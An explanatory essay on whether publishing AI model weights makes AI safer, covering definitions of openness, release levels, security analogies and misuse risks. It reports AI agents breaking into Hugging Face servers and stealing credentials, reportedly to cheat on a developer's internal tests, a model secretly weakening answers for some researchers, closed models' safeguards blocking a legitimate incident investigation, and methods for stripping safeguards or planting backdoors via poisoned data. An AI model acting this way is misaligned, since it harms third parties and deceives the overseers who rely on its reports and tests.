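# Does openness make AI safer? The dispute over open-source and open-weight models since the Bletchley summit

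## What "open" means for an AI model, and how the argument began

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

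Once training ends, the developer can keep the model closed, holding the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model through an app or a paid service, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. Or it can release an open-weight model by posting the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. The OECD's *AI openness*, a summary for policymakers from August 2025, puts open-weight models at more than half of all commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on).

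People who study AI disagree about whether publishing a model's weights makes the world safer. Supporters say it does, because anyone can then inspect, test and repair the model. Opponents say that publishing a powerful model gives its dangerous abilities to everyone, and that nobody can take them back. The dispute has continued at every international AI summit since the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It began before that summit, and the unclear meaning of "open" has confused it from the start.

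### What a developer can publish

A developer can release or withhold each part of a model separately. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines what each part would let an outsider do.

A model's weights are useless without its architecture, the code that lays out its structure, but anyone who has both has the model for most practical purposes. They can run it with very little computing power. They can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further on new examples, which can add skills or change how it behaves. Running the model also takes inference code, but outsiders can easily write their own, and it need not match the developer's.

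Training code lets an outsider rebuild the model from scratch, provided they also have data and a great deal of computing power. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model, one near the highest level of ability at the time, at $10–100 million in 2023. Only large technology companies, states and very well-funded start-ups could pay that. Smaller disclosures can still help such rivals. Publishing the best training settings, for instance, spares them an expensive search.

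The training data matters most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives bias as an example. To find out whether a model merely repeats the biases in its data or amplifies them, a researcher has to compare the model's biases with those in the data. Researchers can also check whether the data included the questions from a test the model did well on. Documentation and evaluation results are easier to share, and outsiders can learn from them what the developer looked for and found.

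Even the fullest release leaves out the unwritten know-how of a laboratory's engineers, which Seger and colleagues count as a component in its own right. A legal right to modify a model is also worth little to someone who cannot afford the hardware, and *When Openness Fails* (2025) treats this as a failure of openness in itself. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that ease of use also affects risk, because a convenient interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model, whether it is open or closed.

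### Why weights are not source code

The phrase "open source" comes from software, where it has a fairly exact meaning. Programmers write source code as text that other programmers can read, and a computer then translates it into a form it can run. Open-sourcing a program means publishing the readable version under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the code.

Model weights differ from source code. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts them with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, notes that people wrote Linux, developers can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from the source. A large language model has none of these properties. Its behaviour emerges from training, often in ways that its own makers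 can't predict or explain. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also says that a model, unlike source code, is not inherently understandable to a human.

A programmer who finds a fault in open-source software can often identify the line responsible and correct it. Observing a fault in an open-weight model is useful, but there is no equivalent line to correct. The usual remedy is more training, followed by more testing to see whether it worked.

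Weights are hard to read, like the compiled programs that software companies ship to customers, but they are easier to alter. People can change them through fine-tuning without understanding them first. Much of what both camps say is based on this combination.

An outsider also cannot repeat the training without the data, and may not get an exact copy even with it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an attempt to build a fully open AI search system, explains that two training runs with the same data, code and settings will still probably produce different weights, because of small differences in hardware and software and because some operations don't give identical results each time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about releases that disclose every component. The retrained model may perform just as well as the original, but an outsider cannot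 use it to check that the original was built from the disclosed components, as a Linux user can by rebuilding the software and comparing it with what the developer released.

### The quarrel over the definition

In 2024 the OSI tried to settle what "open-source AI" should mean. Version 1.0 of its definition took two years of work, according to InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024). As the Open Source Initiative has it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to supply:

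- the weights and other parameters
- the complete code for training and running the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The third item was controversial because it requires information about the data, but not always the data itself. Developers must share any data they can legally pass on, and say where to get data that is public or for sale. They may withhold data they cannot share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail.

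The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, thought it made no sense for the OSI's definition to let developers withhold training data. He argued that the data is the source code, because it is how a model gets programmed, and that the definition suits companies that want both secrecy and a good name. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends free software, objected that a substantially equivalent dataset is not the original. Some developers of Debian, a version of Linux with strict rules on what it will include, held that most models meeting the OSI's definition would fail Debian's rules.

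The OSI replies that researchers who modify a finished model don't necessarily need its original data, and that demanding all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Both sides seem right about different activities. People adapting a model mostly need its weights and code, but for an audit, a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data itself, since the developer writes it and nobody can search it for something the developer missed.

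Even the looser standard excludes most of the famous "open" models. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, a handful passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had legal terms that broke the rules, or both. Llama 2's licence, for example, bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially, and forbids using its outputs to train other large language models.

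The argument has not ended. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) are a series of meetings on the definition's future, which began two years after its release. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) conceded that the meaning of both "open-weight" and "open source" AI "remains contested", and proposed four labels of their own. From most to least open:

- *Open Source AI with Open Data*: weights, all code and all training data, under an open-source licence
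- *Open Source AI*: the same, except that a description may stand in for data that the developer cannot share
- *Open Weights AI*: weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence
- *Weights Available AI*: weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts their use

Llama 2 would belong in the last group.

The quarrel over what counts as "open" has less bearing on safety than its heat suggests. The OSI says its definition does not cover responsible development, which it regards as a separate conversation. Licence terms also do little to stop misuse. Seger and colleagues set them aside, arguing that breaches are hard to trace and that someone planning serious harm will not worry about breaking a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models, a use the licence prohibited. The risks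 depend on whether the weights are public, but the benefits also depend on what else is released, because outsiders can inspect a model only to a limited extent without its data and training code.

### From internal use to full release

Between total secrecy and total disclosure there are many stopping places. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven:

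| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's chosen app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a custom version on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek R1 |
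| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this without restriction | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The GPT-J example comes from Solaiman, who places it at the fully open end of her own scale.

Two further choices are independent of the categories in the table. A developer can gate a model by offering it only to vetted people, and can stage a release by widening access or publishing larger versions over weeks or months. Gating works fairly well while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can close an account. Solaiman warns that it works badly for downloads, since a researcher with a copy can pass it to someone without permission.

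The biggest change comes between the fourth and fifth rows, because from the fifth row on, requests no longer have to go through a machine that the developer controls.

### What a developer gives up

Crossing that line costs the developer four kinds of control.

Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer see by default what they do with it. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where someone might run a downloaded model: their own computer, a general cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, or a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer might arrange some monitoring with the specialist hosts, but it can't do so for people's own computers.

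A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer choose its users, whereas a closed developer can refuse a customer or shut down an account. The open-weight developer can write conditions into a licence, but these have the weaknesses already described.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot be sure that later fixes will reach anyone. A fix to a closed model reaches every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which users may not adopt. Products that others have built on the old version keep the flaw until their owners update them. Seger and colleagues note that anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason not to update.

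The developer also cannot withdraw the model. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people find models, can take the files down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers. But existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can post it again. In 2023 Seger and colleagues put the usual size of a weights file at under 256 gigabytes, small enough to share without leaving a trace.

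Both camps accept that release is irreversible, but they disagree about what follows from it. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers keeps its patients' data in the building, and no company can switch the model off. Scientists also benefit, because closed developers regularly retire old models, and experiments that used them can then no longer be repeated. A closed model also stays closed only while its weights are secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

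### How the argument began

For a long time, openness was normal in AI. Researchers published their methods, and companies gave away their tools, including Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, the two main software kits for building models. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and put the promise of openness in its name.

In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on the possible effects of openness in AI, by which he meant sharing source code, scientific discoveries and AI platforms. Chatham House, a London policy institute, summarised the paper in a 2024 essay that argues for open-source AI. Bostrom judged that openness would probably be good on balance in the short and medium term, but he was less confident about the long term. Openness might keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI, but it might also make the race to build very advanced systems closer,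 and competitors in a close race may skimp on safety. Versions of both arguments recur throughout the later dispute.

The question became practical in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English. The company worried that people would use it to produce disinformation on a large scale, so it released four versions in stages between February and November, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion, while it and outside partners studied the risks. It also withheld the training dataset and some of the code, according to a news report from the time quoted in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during those months, but that doesn't show whether the caution worked or the model was too weak to need it.

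GPT-2 marked a turn towards closed release. Solaiman charted the release of prominent models from 2018 to 2022 and found that large companies increasingly kept their most powerful language models closed, while models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, and by February 2023 it was saying that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". Chatham House noted that critics wondered how much of this was about safety and how much was about protecting a product.

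Others went the opposite way. More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, a multilingual model, in public. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures. The company had planned a staged release, starting with a version on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days after that version appeared. Users soon got around the model's filters, and Kapoor and colleagues describe how pornography made with models derived from it spread across the internet, including images of real people who had not consented.

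Early in 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, giving the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody leaked the weights, and they have been on the internet ever since. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released the model.

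In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2, this time allowing most businesses to use them, and called the model open source. The OSI complained that the label was false.

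## The case that openness makes AI safer

Two months after Llama 2 came out, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, defended the company's approach before the US Senate's intelligence committee. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he argued that open release lets more people test advanced models and find their weaknesses, which an open community can then fix in public view. He added that not every model can or should be open. Later that year, LeCun, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and staff of Hugging Face signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*.

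The fullest recent version of the case is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter. Twenty-five companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, published it on 24 July, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

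Much of the letter is about business. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. On safety, they concede "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they hold that closed models are not safe either, because they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". In their view, defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and many teams working on an open model will find and fix more of its weaknesses. They also warn that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They ask the government for shared computing power, datasets and testing tools, and for safety rules that respond to demonstrated harms.

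Many of the signatories stand to gain if open models spread. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, are trying to depend on it less. Replit, a coding platform built on other companies' models, can get open ones more cheaply. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* notes that Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face have an obvious interest too. OpenAI's motive is less clear, because open models compete with the services it sells. Forlini suggests that it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Closed developers also have money at stake, so motive is a poor guide to which side is right. In 2024 Mozilla accused closed developers of citing misuse to stifle competition and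 limit oversight.

### Finding the faults a developer misses

People who use a closed model can do little more than send it requests and study the replies. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) describes how much more they can do with a fully transparent model, one whose developer has published the weights, the data and the training process. They can read the training code, search the data, measure what happens inside the model as it works, and repeat part of the training to check roughly whether the developer's account is true. Customers of a closed service can't even be sure that the company is running the model it advertises, so they have to look for telltale changes in its answers.

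Access to the weights matters most for faults that a developer has reason to hide or would never think to look for. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), gives examples: a model might repeat foreign propaganda, quietly suppress some of its answers, or insert security holes in the code it writes. An auditor with the weights doesn't need anyone's permission to test for these faults before people rely on the model, or to publish the results.

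How much an auditor can find depends on what the developer has released besides the weights. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Stanford HAI that he agreed with the instinct behind the July letter but thought it didn't go far enough. People who have only the weights can't see what went into the model or why it behaves as it does. "That's not an open model," he said. "That's open distribution." His complaint still applies to most well-known open models, including Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3, which Zingg and colleagues class as open-weight only.

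### What software security teaches

The signatories base much of their case on a comparison with open-source software, which they say has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

The idea dates back to at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can change its key after a theft. The mathematician Claude Shannon later told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe how this became the standard view among security researchers after decades of argument with industry. They grant that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because any flaws remain and an attacker may be the first to find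 them.

Open-source programmers added the claim that if enough people read a program, somebody will spot each fault. Hall and colleagues note that Bruce Schneier has attached two conditions: people must actually study the code, and its developers must fix the faults promptly.

Flaws in public code can go unnoticed when too few people study it, as happened with Heartbleed. This was a mistake in OpenSSL, an open-source program that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The faulty code was public for about two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the mistake in 2014. Only a handful of people maintained OpenSSL, with very little money. One explanation for this kind of neglect, cited by Hall and colleagues, is that the people who benefit from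 open-source software have no matching incentive to work on it.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan deliberately planted the xz backdoor of 2024. Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, and gradually gained partial control of the project. Jia Tan then added code that could have given its author secret access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release, because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. Jia Tan had hidden most of the malicious code outside the readable source, in test files that look like gibberish to a human reviewer.

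Defenders of open source cite both cases as evidence for their side, with some justification. Freund could trace a half-second delay to its cause because he could study the code, and Linux distributors returned to clean versions within days. OpenSSL's maintainers fixed Heartbleed with a few lines of code, which they published the day the bug became public. Public review doesn't reliably find faults, and Freund was lucky. But once one person had found the fault, others could understand and repair it.

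### What carries over to model weights

That second half weakens the comparison with AI, because an open-weight model consists almost entirely of the kind of file in which Jia Tan hid the backdoor.

Publishing the training data does not solve this problem. Zingg and colleagues report that a malicious developer can often plant a backdoor in a language model with only a few poisoned documents, and nobody can inspect a whole modern training set closely enough to be confident of finding them. Even an auditor who found them could not prove who was responsible, because an outsider might have put them on a website that the developer later copied.

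Users also can't easily check that the published weights came from the published data, because training is expensive and never exactly repeatable. One technique lets outsiders verify the training of models with about a billion parameters, but it is still too inefficient for frontier models. Another runs the training inside secure hardware that provides evidence of what happened, but users then have to trust whoever certifies the hardware, typically the chip's manufacturer. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of even a fully transparent model still have to place significant trust in its developer.

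Repair is harder still. Simple fixes, such as a little extra safety training, are not very robust, and a lasting repair would probably require training the model again. A closed developer can put a filter in front of a faulty model while it works on a better fix, but nobody can force people who run the model themselves to use one. This also weakens coordinated disclosure, one of the security profession's most useful practices, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes only after a delay. The delay gives the developer time to get a fix to users, but the developer of an open-weight model has no sure way to do that.

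Open-source software and AI models also differ in who a flaw can hurt. A flaw in OpenSSL endangered the people running it, so they had good reason to install the fix. Similarly, a bank whose model writes insecure code or treats some customers unfairly will want the better version. But if the fault is that a model will help its user attack somebody else, that user doesn't want it fixed. Kerckhoffs's principle gives little help here, because it assumes that the defender still has a secret key after the enemy has stolen the machine, and someone who has downloaded a model has all of it.

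The many-eyes argument is fairly strong for faults that harm a model's own users, if people look for them, but weak for safeguards against malicious users. What outsiders learn from an open model can still improve the next one. But Zingg and colleagues find that access to the weights in particular makes attacks on a model more successful. They stress that their assessment reflects present tools and could change with better ways of reading or repairing weights.

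### Defenders need what attackers have

Security professionals have long published tools for breaking into computers so that owners can test their own systems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Columbia University organised with Mozilla, quotes the US government's cybersecurity agency as reporting a general consensus in the security community that such tools help defenders more than they help attackers, many of whom would obtain them anyway. Nvidia and its co-signatories argue that the same is true of AI models.

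Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an example from that same month, in which a system of autonomous AI agents broke into some of the company's servers, stole credentials and spread across several internal clusters over a weekend. The company needed AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. It first tried leading closed models through their commercial interfaces, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The model finished in hours a job that would usually take days, and the analysis did not send the attack data or the credentials outside the company.

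The episode shows that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them, which is a narrower claim than the one in the letter. A closed developer could meet part of that need by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Data privacy is a better reason for wanting the weights, since even a vetted customer of a closed service would have to send the log to another company.

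One incident can't settle whether wide access helps defenders *more* than attackers. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, chief executive Dario Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would favour attackers, and that it would make safeguards harder to develop. He worried most about biology, where defence could take years. A company can patch a server overnight if it knows what to patch, so the letter's argument is much more plausible for computer security than for disease.

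### Single points of failure

The attack on Hugging Face became a stronger example for the signatories once the attacker was identified. On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the attack. Later that month, Forlini reports, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried it out in an attempt to cheat on OpenAI's internal tests. The signatories could now point to a closed developer whose models had failed in a way that the victim could see but not explain.

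This is good evidence that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. It is weaker evidence for openness, because the failure happened during a developer's internal testing. A company that plans to publish its weights also has to test the model first, and the same failure could happen then.

The more convincing half of the argument concerns users' dependence on closed models. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, citing security concerns. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, called the move a demonstration of power over who may use AI. He made the same complaint about Anthropic, which had restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing language models and had at first weakened its answers to researchers doing that work without telling them. People who depend on a closed model have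 no remedy against such decisions. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that LeCun, who has since left Meta, told a conference that summer that many companies had grown wary of models that politicians could switch off. Nobody can switch off a model that a user has downloaded and has the hardware to run.

Open weights protect users from a supplier who withdraws the model, but a popular open model can still be a single point of failure if it contains a mistake. Heartbleed did so much damage because roughly half the web had built on the same free component. In his Senate testimony, LeCun presented this kind of sharing as an advantage, saying that one open model could become the industry standard instead of dozens of companies building separate models. Thousands of products would then share any faults it had.

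### Who controls the technology

LeCun thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies or governments will control AI. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of LeCun's speech to a United Nations conference on open source in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Every assistant has biases, he argued, so if they all come from a handful of firms in the United States and China, those firms will shape culture, political opinion and democracy everywhere else. He wants a wide variety of assistants for the same reason that people want a varied press. Most countries can't afford to build a leading model from scratch, but they could adapt an open one to their own languages and values. LeCun thinks fears of AI-assisted weapons and hacking are greatly overstated, and he compared restricting access to AI with restricting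 the printing press in the 15th century.

The economic argument is about who will own the tools that people work with. AI Frontiers' commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their AI from a few large companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will last, writes that he thinks they are the only way for an AI to be truly its user's property. He thinks this could decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Investment is concentrated, with OpenAI and Anthropic taking more than 60% of all venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026).

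Unlike the others, this argument doesn't depend on open models being less prone to misuse. Someone could accept that publishing weights will lead to more crime and still prefer that to a world where three companies decide what everybody's assistant will say. But nobody knows how to weigh more cyberattacks against a loss of independence.

Open weights also do less against powerful states than against powerful companies. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for conquest and repression. He points out that the most dangerous such model may be one trained in secret and given only to the army and security services. Publishing other models would not prevent this, although it might leave everyone else less far behind.

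### Do open models really spread power?

Some critics of big technology companies share LeCun's worry about a few firms controlling AI but don't believe that open models will prevent it. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made this objection in their August 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. Whittaker is president of Signal, an encrypted messaging service whose code is open source, so the objection hardly reflects hostility to openness itself.

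Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, restates the case that open models do not challenge the concentration of power. Even an open model needs huge amounts of data, labour and computing infrastructure, which only a few companies have. Those companies also keep their hold on customers, their economies of scale and their ability to set the tools and standards that everyone else works with. Whittaker grants that open models are useful. An organisation can keep confidential data on its own premises, and researchers can examine and extend a published dataset. Signal itself uses a small open model to blur faces in photographs. But she argues that people assume open AI will decentralise power, as open-source software arguably did, and that this belief distracts them from measures that might.

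The supply of open models supports her argument. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that OpenAI and Google publish some weights but keep their most capable systems closed, and by summer 2026 even LeCun saw no credible Western provider of open platforms left. AI Frontiers' commentary, though enthusiastic, admits that perhaps only firms with another profitable business can afford to give frontier models away, and maybe only for a time. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson imagines a near future in which most of the developers that now publish their best weights have stopped. Existing copies would survive but fall further behind each year.

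*AI and the Commons* (2024), by the European think tank Open Future, responds directly to Widder, West and Whittaker and accepts most of their critique. It agrees that openness is not a cure-all and can strengthen dominant companies as well as challenge them. Open Future still thinks openness is worth preserving, and wants governments to pay for the public computing power and shared datasets that openness alone does not provide.

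There is some evidence that openness has spread power among the developers of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracks downloads from Hugging Face over the site's whole recorded history. Before late 2022, the 100 most popular developers accounted for more than 90% of downloads. Market power then became more dispersed as new kinds of model, especially image generators, became popular. But Whittaker's objection is about who can afford to make models, which download counts don't measure.

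Her critics and allies now ask for similar things. The July letter's request for public computing power and shared training data implies that open weights alone are not enough. LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, which held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026. Countries, universities and companies would train one large model together, each on its own computers, and exchange only the model's parameters so that nobody had to hand over data. If it works, it would spread the power to build a leading model as well as to use one. The participants would still have to buy chips, and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel have already joined.

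## The case that releasing powerful models spreads danger

People can oppose the release of the most powerful models without opposing openness in general. In 2023, Seger and colleagues judged that openness in AI had clearly done more good than harm so far, and they did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They worried about models that developers would probably build soon. They argued that the risks of publishing some of those models would outweigh the benefits, and that developers should keep the weights private, at least at first.

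The reasoning goes like this:

1. Some models can, or soon will, help people cause harm on a huge scale.
2. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can see what those people do with their copies, or stop them.
4. Nobody can take the copies back.
5. A developer therefore has to misjudge a dangerous model only once for the mistake to be permanent.

Few supporters of open weights deny that developers lose control of the models they publish. The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous those models are and whether attackers gain more from them than defenders do.

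### How one release could do lasting harm

Seger and colleagues use "extreme harm" to mean something like killing tens of thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They had in mind biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and highly effective political manipulation. In 2023 they thought models were arguably not yet capable of causing such harm. Official concern has grown since. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, frontier developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible possibility. Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, has found that Claude outscores specialists on some biology tests, though it cautions that such tests can't show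 whether the knowledge would be useful in practice.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei names biology as by far his greatest worry, because an attack could be so destructive and is so hard to defend against. A passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the most likely individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable people, many of whom lack the skill to kill on a large scale without help. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as that help becomes available. But with millions of people able to get it over several years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, potentially with millions of casualties.

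The cost would not stop such a person. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model. Running it cost a user between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt, or about $4 an hour for rented chips. Running a model for thousands of customers is expensive, but an attacker might need only a few good answers, such as the location of one serious flaw in the software that controls a power grid.

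Safeguards would not reliably stop them either. Seger and colleagues knew of no dependable way to keep people from removing safeguards from public weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face that have had every safeguard deliberately removed. People can also train a published model further to give it dangerous skills, although that takes suitable data and some expertise. Public weights can also help people attack other models. Researchers who studied two open models found attacks that also worked on the closed models behind ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

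A closed developer has more ways to respond to misuse. Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or weapons work, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The company can also give different people different versions of a model. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 with blocks on cybersecurity and biology requests, and offered the same model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The same month, the Chinese company Z.ai published the open-weight model GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that attackers could now run long hacking jobs "from the shadows", and predicted a black market in access to open models, similar to the markets in malware and stolen passwords.

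Because nobody can reverse a release, mistakes accumulate. If each release of a powerful model independently had a 2% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in 50 releases would be about 64%. A single careful developer can't do much about this if others are less careful. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 and trained a version for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

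But the danger from a permanent release can fade. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to publish once society has better defences. Their argument therefore supports delaying a release much better than it supports keeping a model closed forever, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can catch up.

### When knowledge helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe set out the main theory of this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), starting from the dispute over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Researchers who published similar models had borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that wrongdoers would build such a model anyway, that defenders need to study the attack, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show that holding it back was futile.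 Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold outside computer security.

They compare what publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Publication matters less to anyone who would have got the knowledge anyway, or who can't put it to use. For defenders, the value also depends on:

- how many more people will start working on a solution
- whether an effective solution exists at all
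- how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

Publication helps some attackers much more than others. A state with its own AI laboratory may gain little, and so may someone too unskilled to use what they download. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply published research but could not have produced it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Published code is especially useful to less skilled attackers, and published weights to those who can't afford the training. If Amodei is right that a model can also make up for missing skill, the zone is wider than it was in 2020.

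Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the popular defence that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Their question is sensible for a profession or a regulator, but less useful to a single company, which can't make its rivals hold back and may achieve little by holding back alone.

### A software flaw and a virus

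Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program, warns the maintainer privately, and publishes the details a few weeks later. Attackers can now read about the flaw, but they might well have found it anyway, because new flaws constantly appear in software and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The maintainer can often write a patch in days or weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to many users. Publication helps defenders more than attackers in this case, because defenders can use what they learn to fix the flaw.

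If someone publishes a way to make a dangerous new virus, attackers gain a lot, because few of them could have worked it out for themselves. Defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it in enormous quantities and persuade the public to take it. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists had the virus's genome in January 2020 and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, far faster than usual, but many people in poor countries were still waiting for a first dose a year later. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine at all. Knowing how to make a weapon also may not help much with stopping it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of plans for a uranium centrifuge, which don't help anyone build a better bunker.

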